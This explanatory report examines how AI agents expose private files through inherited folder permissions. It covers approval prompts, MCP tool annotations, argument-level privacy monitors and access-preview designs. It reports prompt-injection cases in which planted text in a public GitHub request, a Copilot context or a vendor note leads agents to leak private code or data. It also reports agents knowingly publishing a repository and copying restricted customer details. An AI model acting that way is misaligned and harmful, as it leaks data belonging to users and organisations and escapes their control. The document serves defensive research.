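In July 2026, researchers at the security company Noma Labs demonstrated that a GitHub agent could expose private data. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that they posted a request on a public repository belonging to an organisation whose agent could also read a private one. The agent followed the request and posted material from the private repository in a public comment. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) collects press reports of an earlier flaw, in which planted instructions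 could make GitHub's coding assistant leak private code.

The last step of an induced exposure can look just like that of an unprompted one. A comment on a public repository is public whether a user, an attacker or a benchmark's instructions led the agent to post it. But an attacker who induces an exposure knows where the data will appear and is waiting for it, whereas a screenshot in an employee's forgotten repository may never be seen. Filtering out planted instructions would make induced exposures less likely, but it would not have prevented PixelLeak, which involved no planted instructions.

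The speedrun shows that the two kinds can have a similar cause, because the model there also followed text it had come across instead of its user's instructions. The people who wrote the benchmark's instructions meant no harm and did not know that OpenAI wanted its result kept private, so the exposure was unprompted in the sense used here. A model that gave its user's instructions priority would still have avoided it.

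### Inherited access and omitted settings

None of these incidents is a simple case of a file inheriting readers from a shared folder. The closest is a finding by Apiiro, another security company, about passwords in Claude Code's settings files.

Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a file in the project's folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public repositories, exposing 2,539 secrets. Claude Code sets Git, the program that records changes to code, to leave the file out, but that setting stays on the developer's computer and doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine.

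Anyone who could see the repositories could see these files, and agents were often involved in adding them. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with real secrets (49 per cent), Claude was listed as a co-author of a commit, or recorded set of changes, to the file. That doesn't establish that the agent put the file online, because a developer may have uploaded the commit later, or made a private repository public without remembering what was in it.

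Gitshot is the best example of omitted settings involving agents. Other reports describe people publishing AI-built apps too widely, as with Grok. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) covers findings by the security company Red Access about several app-building services. One of them, Base44, replied that the owners of two apps had deliberately made them public. Lovable said it couldn't check the claims without the apps' addresses. An outsider who finds an open app often can't tell whether its owner chose that setting or overlooked it.

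The small number of reported cases from Google Drive or SharePoint is weak evidence that agents rarely expose files there. Glow, Apiiro and Claroc all studied material that anyone could reach from the internet, so they could count exposures without an organisation's help. If an agent moves a salary file into a folder that 4,000 colleagues can read, outside researchers can't see it. Somebody inside the company would have to notice the change, work out that an agent had made it and decide to disclose it publicly.

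## Can the person approving the call, or the agent making it, foresee the exposure?

A person who approves an agent's file move usually can't tell from the approval prompt who will gain access, and the agent may not know either. Neither sees the list of readers unless someone looks it up.

### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt is the message in which an agent asks a person to allow a tool call before it runs. For one of the twelve files in the earlier example, it might look like this:

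```
Allow this action?
move_file
{ "item": "{item-id}", "new_parent": "{folder-id}" }
```

Some agents may show names instead of identifiers, but a name like "Project archive" doesn't tell the approver who can read the folder either.

| What the approver needs to know | What the prompt shows | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| What the file contains | An identifier or a name | In the file |
| Who can read it now | Nothing | Permissions on the file and its present folder |
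| Who can read the destination | An identifier or a name | Permissions on the new folder and the folders above it |
| Who would gain access | Nothing | A comparison of the two groups, which gives 38 people |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also advises agent software to show the call's inputs beforehand, so that users can catch malicious or accidental data leaks. Showing the inputs works for an email, because they include the recipient. The inputs for a move are two identifiers, so software can follow the advice fully without showing who will be able to read the moved item.

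*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and classed 31 of them as "uninformative approval", where the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A folder identifier is similarly uninformative, since its effect depends on something the approver hasn't opened.

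One approval can also cover later calls that have a different effect. If a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command that copies a weekly report into a shared folder, the command can run next week without a prompt, even if an administrator has since opened the folder to 4,000 people.

### Tool annotations

A server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol can attach short labels, called annotations, that describe how each tool behaves. Four of them are true-or-false hints that the agent's software can use to decide whether to ask for approval. The definitions and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, and the last column applies the hints to a tool that moves files within one company's drive.

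| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | Likely value for a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, not only additions | True | False, though debatable |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | True |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool can interact with an open-ended set of outside entities | True | False |

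None of the four hints indicates that the tool can change who reads something. A tool that renames files could have the same four values, even though renaming a file doesn't expose it to anyone.

The correct value of `destructiveHint` is debatable because the protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. A move deletes nothing, and a developer could argue that giving 38 more people access is an addition. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* instead says the hint should be true if the tool can cause outcomes that are irreversible or hard to reverse. An exposure might well qualify, because moving the file back ends the 38 people's access, but they may already have read or copied it.

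OpenAI lets developers set `openWorldHint` to false if the tool is limited to a private account or workspace, even one hosted by another company. A move that exposes salaries to 4,000 colleagues stays inside the workspace, so false would be a fair label.

Accurate labels could therefore make a confirmation prompt less likely. If the server omits the hints, the agent's software should assume that the move is destructive and reaches the outside world, and either assumption is a reason to ask. Under *Class ToolAnnotations*, neither reason applies once a developer has filled in the values above. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a third-party blog post, describes similar logic in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. In the post's flowchart, a tool flagged for external access triggers a confirmation dialog, while a tool without the flag follows the user's configured approval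 policy. OpenAI itself states only that annotations help ChatGPT and Codex choose suitable confirmation behaviour.

Under the protocol, agent software should treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server could falsely label a deletion tool as read-only. But even truthful hints, like the fixed labels in Owiredu-Ashley's scoring program, can't vary with the file or folder.

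The person approving the call probably doesn't see the hints. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that no client (the agent's side of the connection) displayed them in approval prompts.

### Proposals for labels about sensitivity

The same post lists five open proposals for new annotations or related features. "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations" is the closest to the problem. People at GitHub and OpenAI drafted it together in response to gaps they had found when using the protocol. kapil8811 submitted code to support the draft in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The code lets a server declare how sensitive data is, using categories such as financial data and credentials, and where a tool's inputs and outputs go.

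A sensitivity label would help with the first row of the approver's table, the file's contents. A label for the output's destination comes closer to describing an audience, but "the company's drive" can contain folders with very different readers. The protocol already has a field called `audience`, but its documented values are "user" and "assistant", so it indicates whether content is meant for the person or the model.

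A group working on annotations also plans to discuss whether software should evaluate some of them at runtime. Runtime evaluation would suit a move much better, because the server could look up the destination folder and return a label for that one call.

OpenAI requires developers who submit a plugin to use `openWorldHint` to label tools that interact with public platforms or create publicly visible content. This rule clearly covers a tool that creates public GitHub repositories. It is harder to apply to a tool that moves files, because one folder may be private and another open to anyone with the link. Setting the hint to true gives private moves the same warning as public ones, while setting it to false leaves public moves without a warning.

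OpenAI appears to require a fixed value for each annotation, even when the answer depends on how the tool is used. According to *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on its developer forum, reviewers told one developer to set the annotations to true or false for every tool and to justify each choice by what the tool does.

### An experiment on approving agents' actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of an approval prompt matter. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each approved or denied 12 proposed agent actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start.

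In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note with planted instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The approver can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

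The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different prompt. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second added the exact arguments of the call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the facts from the log into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, but didn't tell the approver whether this broke the rules.

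| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the simplest prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The further gain from stating the consequence was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but it is uncertain, with a 95 per cent credible interval from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

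Approvers may well do worse with a file move than they did in the experiment. Seeing the exact arguments presumably helped them there because some violations were visible in the arguments, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. A move's arguments include no recipient, and a full log would help only if the agent had looked up the destination folder's permissions.

Stating the consequence did not reduce approvals of unsafe actions when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the log. Access can also depend on a chain. A prompt might correctly show that 38 people will gain access to the salary files but omit the 4,000 who can reach them through an agent that one of the 38 has published.

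The experiment concerned forbidden data flows, so it doesn't measure how well people predict inherited permissions. Drive shows a notice when a move could change access, which suggests that Google doesn't expect people to predict the change themselves, even when they can see both folders on screen.

### What the agent knows

An agent can fail to prevent an exposure for different reasons:

- It doesn't know who can read the destination, because none of its tools can tell it.
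- It has a tool that lists permissions but doesn't use it before the move.
- It knows who will gain access and goes ahead anyway.

The agent in Glow's Minesweeper test belongs in the last group, since its reasoning shows that it knew the repository was public. More information would not have changed what it did. A missing tool is easier to fix, and an agent that has the tool but doesn't use it might need only an instruction to check.

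An experiment could separate these cases by asking an agent to move a salary file into a folder that 40 people can read, under three conditions. In the first, the agent can move files but can't list permissions. In the second, it can do both. In the third, the names of the 40 readers are already in its context. An agent that warns about the exposure only in the third condition understands the risk but doesn't check for it. If an agent moves the file without comment in all three, better access to permission records won't solve the problem.

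Most existing tests of agents don't measure whether an agent can foresee exposure. In their survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that runs an agent under one explicit privacy policy everywhere it handles data. The sharing tool in *BLINDSPOT* names the recipient, so an agent doesn't have to look anything up to know that it is sharing.

Hossain and colleagues also tested two AI models as agents, separately from their human volunteers. The agents received the task's restrictions along with descriptions of their tools. In 120 runs with planted malicious instructions, one agent proposed an unauthorised action 58 times and the other 64 times, so stating the restrictions was not enough to prevent violations. But the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, are small and much weaker than current leading systems, and the planted instructions pushed them towards the violation.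 The results are therefore weak evidence of what a stronger agent would do when tidying a folder with nobody interfering.

Another possibility is to have a second model approve the calls. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested language models in this role. Each model received the user's request and the approval request for a single action, and was told to approve the action only if the user had asked for it and to deny anything that could harm the user.

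Suppose such a model reviews the twelve file moves. The user asked the agent to tidy up the project files, and moving them into a project folder fits that request. Even if the model is very good at comparing the two texts, it might approve the moves, because neither text mentions the folder's 40 readers. A second model is useful here only if somebody also shows it the folder's permissions or gives it a tool to look them up.

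### Would people read a better prompt?

People may ignore longer prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had turned approval off or otherwise let actions through automatically. According to the study, some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

In the approval experiment, the median time for a prompt that states the consequence was 33.2 seconds. At that rate, 200 prompts would take about an hour and 50 minutes. Two hundred of the simplest prompts would take 54 minutes, which is still a lot for a task the user wanted to delegate. Participants also rated the two detailed prompts as much more demanding than the simplest one.

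Repeated prompts may lose their effect too. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when they resembled familiar ones. Their own participants had good reason to stay alert because they saw a violation in half of all cases, whereas an office worker might see one in several hundred. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who use coding agents, proposes as a hypothesis for others to test that developers review requests less closely as a session goes on.

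These are good reasons to show fewer prompts, and access changes lend themselves to that. Most reads, edits and renames add no readers, so an agent could run them without asking and stop only when a call would let somebody new in. It could also combine similar calls. The twelve moves need one prompt:

```
Move 12 files to "Project archive"?
38 more people will be able to read each file.
```

Drive's notice is already selective, since it doesn't appear for every move.

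Hossain and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many prompts a filter could remove. They built software that checks each proposed action against the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returned "violation" or "unknown" for 113 of 120 actions that broke a restriction, and for 7 of 120 that didn't. Suppose that 1 in 100 actions breaks a restriction, and that a person sees only the actions that the software doesn't mark as allowed. Out of 1,000 actions,

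10 × 113/120 + 990 × 7/120 ≈ 9.4 + 57.8 ≈ 67

The person would answer about 67 prompts instead of 1,000, and about 9 of them would concern a real violation. Fewer than one violation in the 1,000 actions would get past the filter. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the software performs as well in an office as it did on scripted test cases.

It also doesn't show that people would read the remaining 67 prompts carefully. The experiment varied what a prompt contained but not how often people saw one, and Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how rare the violations are. A filter based on added readers could trigger constantly in a company where almost every folder belongs to a team. Moving a lunch menu into the team folder adds readers just as moving a salary file does, so the filter would probably also have to consider the file's contents.

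## Can software detect the change in access before the call runs?

Before an agent moves a file, software can work out who would gain access to it if it can look up the permissions on the file, its current folder and the destination folder. Several recent privacy checks for agents look mainly at the values in the call, which in a file move are only identifiers.

### Checks on a call's arguments

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes software that removes private details from an agent's calls when the tool doesn't need them. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends a weather service the name and address of a New York cancer hospital. The software would send only "New York, NY".

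The software gives each call a privacy cost, adding up the private items it finds:

cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. The hospital's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, so the original weather call totals 10 and the rewritten one totals 0.

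ToolMinimize reduced the average exposure of private data by 81.2 to 92.0 per cent, depending on the model, in a test on 307 calls from three language models. These figures count only the private items it detected. Its basic version found 43.5 per cent of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and an add-on raised that to 73.9 per cent. The software also rewrote 2 of 20 harmless requests. When Li and Xu ran 20 rewritten tasks against simulated services, 4 failed because the software had removed an address that a maps tool needed.

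The software gives a file move a score of zero because the call contains no private details to add up. Even if the software recognised the file as sensitive, its exposure score depends on who runs the tool, and the same company runs it whether 3 or 4,000 people can read the folder.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) checks where each value in a call came from, whether the task needs it and whether the receiving tool should have it. It then sends the value, asks the user or withholds it. Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 invented tasks, such as booking a hotel. In ordinary tasks, unprotected agents sent 84 per cent of the values they should have withheld or asked about. The rate was 76 per cent in high-risk tasks. ArguShield reduced these rates to 9 and 6 per cent respectively. Removing the check on the receiving tool increased unauthorised releases more than removing either of the other checks.

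That result suggests that a privacy check must account for who will receive the data. ArguShield gets this from the tool's identity and purpose, which works for a hotel's booking service. In a file move, the receiving tool is the file service, but the destination folder determines who gains access.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor with the same difficulty in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. They gave five models a customer's age, gender, income and occupation and asked them to draft a product offer. The models weren't supposed to pass these details on, but most sessions included a memo claiming that the offer required them. The models copied at least one detail into the call in 60 of 120 sessions, including 40 of the 90 in which their instructions restricted such use. The monitor compares each call with the protected values and blocks any call containing a value that the destination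 shouldn't receive. In two small tests, it stopped all 21 forbidden calls and let through the 3 permitted ones, but both tests reused the same 12 synthetic sessions.

The monitor takes the destination from the tool's registration, so an agent can't change it by writing a different one in the call. A tool for moving files has no single destination to register, because the agent chooses the folder each time.

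Checking a call's arguments works better when the call itself contains the private material. For example, ToolMinimize replaces revealing calendar titles with generic ones, which would have hidden the title "Redundancy planning, Leeds" from anyone who could see the meeting room's calendar.

### Why a fixed label per tool is not enough

Another approach is to label tools by what they do and write rules about the labels. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a system of this kind called SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces the rules whatever the agent decides. Each tool gets five labels:

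| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Object | Local, external or physical |
| Action | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate or high |
| Integrity of the result | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy of the result | General or personal |

One of SEAgent's rules blocks an agent from using a moderately or highly sensitive tool to write or execute something after the agent has read unfiltered outside content. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks that use planted instructions, the attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent.

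A file-moving tool doesn't fit the scheme well. If its sensitivity is "high", the rule blocks every move after the agent has read a web page, including moves to a private folder. If the agent has read nothing from outside, the rule lets it move a salary file into a folder open to 4,000 people. Setting the sensitivity to "low" would switch the rule off for all moves. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that SEAgent can't update its labels while it runs. They also assume that an agent oversteps its task only when hostile outside input prompts it to, which excludes cases like PixelLeak.

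SEAgent's rules can also match a call's arguments against a pattern, so an administrator could list the identifiers of forbidden folders. But the list would go out of date as soon as somebody shared another folder with the whole company. The tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol have the same weakness.

The 2026 paper *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes a more flexible check called FlowSeal, which extracts the destination from a writing or sharing call and compares it with lists of trusted and untrusted parties. It would work for a file move if something first used the destination folder's identifier to look up who can read that folder.

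*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a precise way to describe the problem. It distinguishes Req(a), the protected effects that action a requests, from Eff(S, a), the effects it actually has when the system is in state S. A monitor that checks only the request is safe if

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

The condition requires that a call do nothing beyond what the monitor checked. If the monitor records a move as "change this file's folder", the condition fails whenever the new folder adds readers. A developer could satisfy the condition by recording every move as "may expose this file to anyone", but the monitor would then have to treat every move as a possible leak. To tell which moves add readers, the monitor has to check S, here the current permissions.

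### An access preview

An access preview calculates who would gain or lose access before a request runs. For a file move, it could work like this:

1. Resolve the identifiers to find the file o, its present folder p and the new folder q.
2. Read the permissions on all three, including those inherited from folders above, and expand groups into their members. Treat a link for the whole organisation as access for all its employees, and an open link as access for anyone.
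3. Calculate who would gain access: gained = E(q) − (D(o) ∪ E(p)).
4. Compare these people with L(o), the audience allowed for the file's contents.
5. If everyone in "gained" is also in L(o), run the move. Otherwise, ask the user and show who falls outside L(o).
6. Read the file's permissions again after the move and compare them with the prediction.

In the twelve-file example, step 3 finds 38 people for each file. If the files contain salaries and the company allows only its payroll team to read them, and 5 of the 38 are on that team, the prompt would show the other 33.

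The preview needs more requests than the move itself. It has to read permissions on twelve files and two folders, then check the twelve files again after the move. That adds at least 26 reads to the 12 moves, and expanding groups adds more.

Moving a whole folder would be much more expensive if the software had to examine each file inside it. Under the additive rule, however, the people who gain access to any nested file must be in

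E(q) − E(p)

because the other permissions on that file can only reduce the number of newcomers. A single comparison of the two folders therefore gives the largest possible group. If everyone in it may read everything in the folder, the software can skip the individual files. This shortcut isn't safe for moves out of a shared drive that blocks outsiders, because a nested file may have a direct permission that starts working again.

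The hardest part is probably determining L(o), which the service's permission records don't contain. Somebody has to decide that the payroll team may read salaries and that all employees may read the lunch menu. Otherwise, the software has to ask about every new reader or guess from the file's contents, and it will sometimes guess wrong.

### When the preview is wrong or incomplete

A folder's permissions may name a group whose members the agent isn't allowed to see. The software can still compare groups by name, without listing their members. If the same group can read both folders, its members gain no access from the move. If only the new folder includes the group, the prompt should read "everyone in Project Archive Readers, number unknown" instead of leaving the group out of the count.

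On Google Drive, an agent might be able to add files to a folder but lack the sharing rights it needs to see who can read them. Giving the agent those rights would solve this, but would also let it share files directly. It is safer to give them to a separate program that checks the permissions and tells the agent only whether it can add the file. If that program can't read the permissions either, it should block the request, much as OpenClaw now refuses to send a file when it can't look up a chat's participants.

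An administrator might open the destination folder to the whole company after the preview but before the move. Reading the permissions again after the move would reveal the wider access but not prevent it. The service could prevent it by accepting a condition with the request, such as "move this file only if the folder's permissions haven't changed since the preview". It would have to check the condition and move the file as one operation.

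A preview can't list people who join later, such as the 45 extra people who will be in a Teams channel a year from now. Comparing groups helps here too. If the company has approved the group "Payroll" for salary data, that approval covers new members. If it has approved only today's members by name, the software would have to run another check whenever someone joins.

The calculation also misses people who can reach a file through another agent, as in the payroll analyst's case. To include them, the software would need to know which agents run on the new readers' accounts and who can use those agents.

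### How AWS previews access

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) already offers its customers a similar calculation. Its IAM Access Analyzer examines policies, the rules for who may use a resource such as a storage bucket. In 2021, AWS added previews that show the effect of a policy change before a customer makes it (*IAM Access Analyzer now enables you to validate public and cross-account access*, 2021).

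According to AWS's *Previewing access with IAM Access Analyzer APIs*, a program submits the proposed settings, waits for the analysis and then retrieves a list of findings about access from the public or other AWS accounts. Each finding is labeled "New", "Unchanged" or "Changed" relative to existing access. A program could stop whenever a new finding appears. The preview covers storage buckets, encryption keys, roles, message queues and stored secrets. The customer must have an active analyzer for the account and region.

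If a program omits a setting for an existing resource, the AWS preview uses the current value. For a new resource, it uses a default. The preview treats Block Public Access as off for a new bucket but on for a new access point, which is a separate route into a bucket. The same omission can therefore lead to different predictions, but the caller sees the prediction before making the change.

AWS added another kind of check in November 2023. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) says that companies can run these checks automatically when a developer changes a policy. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* now lists three:

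| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | Does the new policy allow anything that the old one didn't? |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` | Does the policy allow access that the company has ruled out? |
| `CheckNoPublicAccess` | Can the policy give the public access to this type of resource? |

Automated reasoning means the software analyses the policy's logic instead of trying sample requests. `CheckNoNewAccess` tests whether the old policy already allows everything the new one allows. This is the same comparison as in the access preview, applied to policies instead of readers.

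These tools show that a large cloud company can predict access changes before they happen, but the person using them already knows that a policy is changing. If an agent copies a salary file into a bucket that is already public, no policy changes, so a policy check has nothing to compare. The previews also cover only access by the public and other accounts, so they wouldn't report that 38 colleagues in the same account had gained access.

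### Attaching allowed readers to data

Information-flow control tracks where data goes after a program has read it. Each piece of data carries a label, and the system checks the label before the data leaves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes labels that list the people allowed to read a document. When an agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ana and Ben may read a salary file, and Ben and Chen may read a performance review, only Ben may read a summary of both.

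Two systems from 2025 apply this idea to agents. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, then checks those records against a policy for each tool. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data and restricts later calls based on the labels. If adding a confidential result to the conversation would tighten those restrictions, FIDES can store the result in a variable that the agent can use without reading.

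Write R(o) for the people allowed to read file o. A system of this kind would permit a move to folder q if

E(o after the move) ⊆ R(o)

Labels on data provide the allowed audience, L(o), that the access preview needs. They don't replace the preview, because the system still needs its step 2 to find the people on the left-hand side.

The file also needs a label before the agent moves it. These systems usually label data as it enters the agent, but a move needs only an identifier, and the file's contents may never leave the file service. The system would have to connect the identifier to the file's restrictions. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that such systems work only where sources and restrictions remain identifiable and accurate at each boundary.

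A file's current permissions don't always match who should be able to read it. If the system used the current readers as the file's label, it would block any move that added a reader, so even putting the lunch menu in the team folder would require an exception.

If the agent summarizes a salary file, the system also has to decide how much of the salary data the summary contains. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking data precisely through a language model an open challenge. The system can safely give the summary every restriction that applied to anything the model read, but almost no one might then be able to read even a harmless summary.

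Ji and colleagues also found a way to misdirect CaMeL. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to take an ID from a recent message and use it to give his daughter access to the front door. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL carried out the planned steps with the attacker's ID. A policy can require such an ID to come from a trusted source, but the homeowner had told the agent to take it from a message.

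*APPA* (2026) checks a call before it runs and checks the returned data before the agent can use it. If either check fails, it suggests ways to continue, such as obtaining authority for that one call. An access preview could also suggest alternatives, such as a shortcut or a more restricted folder, so that the agent has less reason to look for a workaround.

### One request or every possible future

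An access preview can show exactly how one request would change access if it has complete data on the relevant permissions. It is much harder to find out whether a file could ever reach a particular person through some later series of requests.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented a computer system as a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell contains the rights that the user or program has over the object. If certain rights are already in the grid, a command can add or remove rights, or create or delete rows and columns. The three asked whether any series of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it.

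"Protection in Operating Systems" (1976) proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every access-control system, whether a series of commands could leak a right, meaning give it to someone who didn't have it. The proof builds a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The grid that records who has which rights also stores the machine's memory, and the right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict the leak could also predict whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

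The result is about access-control systems in general, so the question may still be answerable for Google Drive or SharePoint. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that an algorithm exists for systems in which each command makes only one basic change. Even where an algorithm exists, running it for thousands of people, groups and apps could take too long to be useful.

Software doesn't have to predict all of an agent's future requests if it checks each one when it arrives. For example, an agent might put a salary file in a private folder and later move that folder into the team's folder. The first check would find no new readers, but the second would find that the move gives the team access to the file. This method fails when some changes bypass the check, such as when an administrator manually adds a person to a group.

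### Limits that don't depend on prediction

A service can also rule out some kinds of access. For example, an administrator might block public storage buckets or stop people from sharing a drive's files outside the company. If P is the set of people the limit allows, E(o) stays within P after any number of requests, so nobody has to predict which requests an agent might make. This holds as long as the limit remains in place and the file stays where the limit applies.

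Bans on certain kinds of access are reliable but crude. A ban on outside sharing would not stop an agent from exposing salaries to 4,000 colleagues, and a ban strict enough to prevent that would also block much ordinary teamwork. Bans are most useful where almost no legitimate task needs the access, such as public access to a payroll bucket.

They also apply only to places the company controls. A company's GitHub organisation settings presumably had no effect on the employees' own repositories in the PixelLeak cases. An agent that can't publish something in the company's storage may try another service, so the company may also need to limit which accounts and services the agent can reach.

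### Logging and undoing a move

If an exposure gets past these checks, the company can still try to reverse it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) suggests classifying agents' calls by whether their effects can be reversed, compensated for or neither, and requiring extra authority for the last kind. A file move is hard to classify this way because the agent can reverse the move but can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

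A useful log would record more than the call:

```
time:          {time of the move}
agent:         {agent and account}
file:          {item-id}
old folder:    {folder-id}, with its readers
new folder:    {folder-id}, with its readers
gained access: 38 people
```

The preview already collects this information, so saving it adds little work.

*Cordon* (2026) describes a side effect as committed once it becomes durable or visible outside the system. Some evidence about whether to commit it may come from several earlier steps. This suggests holding back file moves until the agent has finished. The agent could prepare its new arrangement in a private area or as a list of proposed moves, and the software could then check all twelve moves together before anyone else gained access. The delay matters little when an agent is tidying old files, but it is less practical when colleagues are waiting for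 a document.

If the check in step 6 finds an unexpected reader within seconds of the move, the software can move the file back before many people have had a chance to open it. If the service records who opens files, the company can find out whether anyone opened this one.

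## Should the service, the agent's developer or the user prevent it?

Software can often work out who would gain access to a file before an agent moves it, but somebody has to build that check, switch it on and decide which new readers are acceptable. The cloud service, the agent's developer, the organisation that uses the agent and the employee who gives the instruction could each do part of this, but each also has an argument for leaving it to someone else.

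### The case that the service did its job

People put files in team folders so the team can read them. If each member of a 40-person team added five files a day to shared folders, warning about every inherited permission would produce 200 warnings a day, nearly all about sharing the person wanted. People would soon dismiss the warnings without reading them, including one about a salary file. On this view, the service carried out the request correctly, and a user who wanted a different audience should have chosen a different folder.

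Google appears to hold this position. In August 2025, a security researcher sent a report to Google's vulnerability reward programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The report concerned files in publicly shared Drive folders. Any program with a valid API key, which identifies the calling program, could retrieve names, email addresses, timestamps and links connected with those files without anyone signing in. According to the researcher, Google classified the behaviour as "intended" and as "infeasible to address" under Drive's current design.

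Google takes a similar position in its published policy, *Reporting URLs that give users access to resources*, which discusses reports about links sent to one account that also open from another. Google judges each report in context but often finds the behaviour "intended and well documented", citing Drive's link sharing as an example.

Google does accept some bug reports about sharing. PPC Land's *Google acknowledges Looker Studio sharing privacy bug* describes a fault in Google's tool for building data reports that apparently let other people find "Unlisted" reports through the ordinary interface. Google assigned that bug to its engineers in the same month as the Drive report. The difference seems to be that the Looker Studio fault contradicted a setting the user had chosen, while the Drive behaviour followed from one. By that distinction, an agent moving an item into a shared folder would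 count as "intended" behaviour.

The verdict is easier to defend for the inherited access than for the metadata. Someone who opens a folder to the public presumably wants strangers to read the files, but may not expect them to collect colleagues' email addresses. "Infeasible to address" also differs from "intended", because a change can be too difficult to make even if users would want it.

This position is harder to defend when one person opens a folder and another adds a file to it, which may happen years later. Malwarebytes' *Be careful what you put in “anyone with the link” Google Docs* (2026) reports that Ateam, a Japanese game developer, left Drive material open to anyone with the link from March 2017 to November 2023. The material comprised 1,369 files with personal data on 935,779 people. An employee who added a file to such a folder in 2022 would have been relying on a choice somebody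 else made in 2017. Documentation explains that anyone who can read the folder can read the file, but it doesn't show that employee, or an agent, who the current readers are.

### The case for making disclosure explicit

The opposing view is that a request should not widen access unless the caller has asked for that. Claroc's proposals for Grok, which included private access by default, go in this direction. A service could go further by requiring every request that creates an item to specify an audience, and by refusing a move that would add readers until the caller confirms it. For the twelve-file example, an invented refusal might look like this, supposing that 2 of the 38 new readers work for another company:

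```
HTTP/1.1 409 Conflict
{ "error": "readers_would_increase",
  "new_readers": 38,
  "outside_organisation": 2 }
```

The strongest argument for making the service responsible is that a single change there would protect every agent and ordinary program that uses it, including those whose developers never thought about inherited access. The service also already holds the permission records.

The objection about constant warnings is weaker when a program receives them, because repeated error messages don't cause fatigue in software. The service could also refuse only moves that give outsiders access, which wouldn't disrupt most teamwork but also wouldn't prevent exposure to colleagues.

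Compatibility is a more serious difficulty, because existing programs that omit the audience parameter would stop working once it became compulsory. Google's change to restricted files suggests that a service can manage this. Google gave programmers about a year between releasing limited-access folders and the date set for applying the new behaviour to all requests.

A required parameter also makes disclosure visible but doesn't prevent it. Glow's test agent, for example, knowingly chose to make its repository public. An agent that received the refusal above could repeat the request with a confirmation added. To prevent this, the service would have to accept the confirmation only with a credential that the agent doesn't hold, such as one belonging to a person or a separate checking program.

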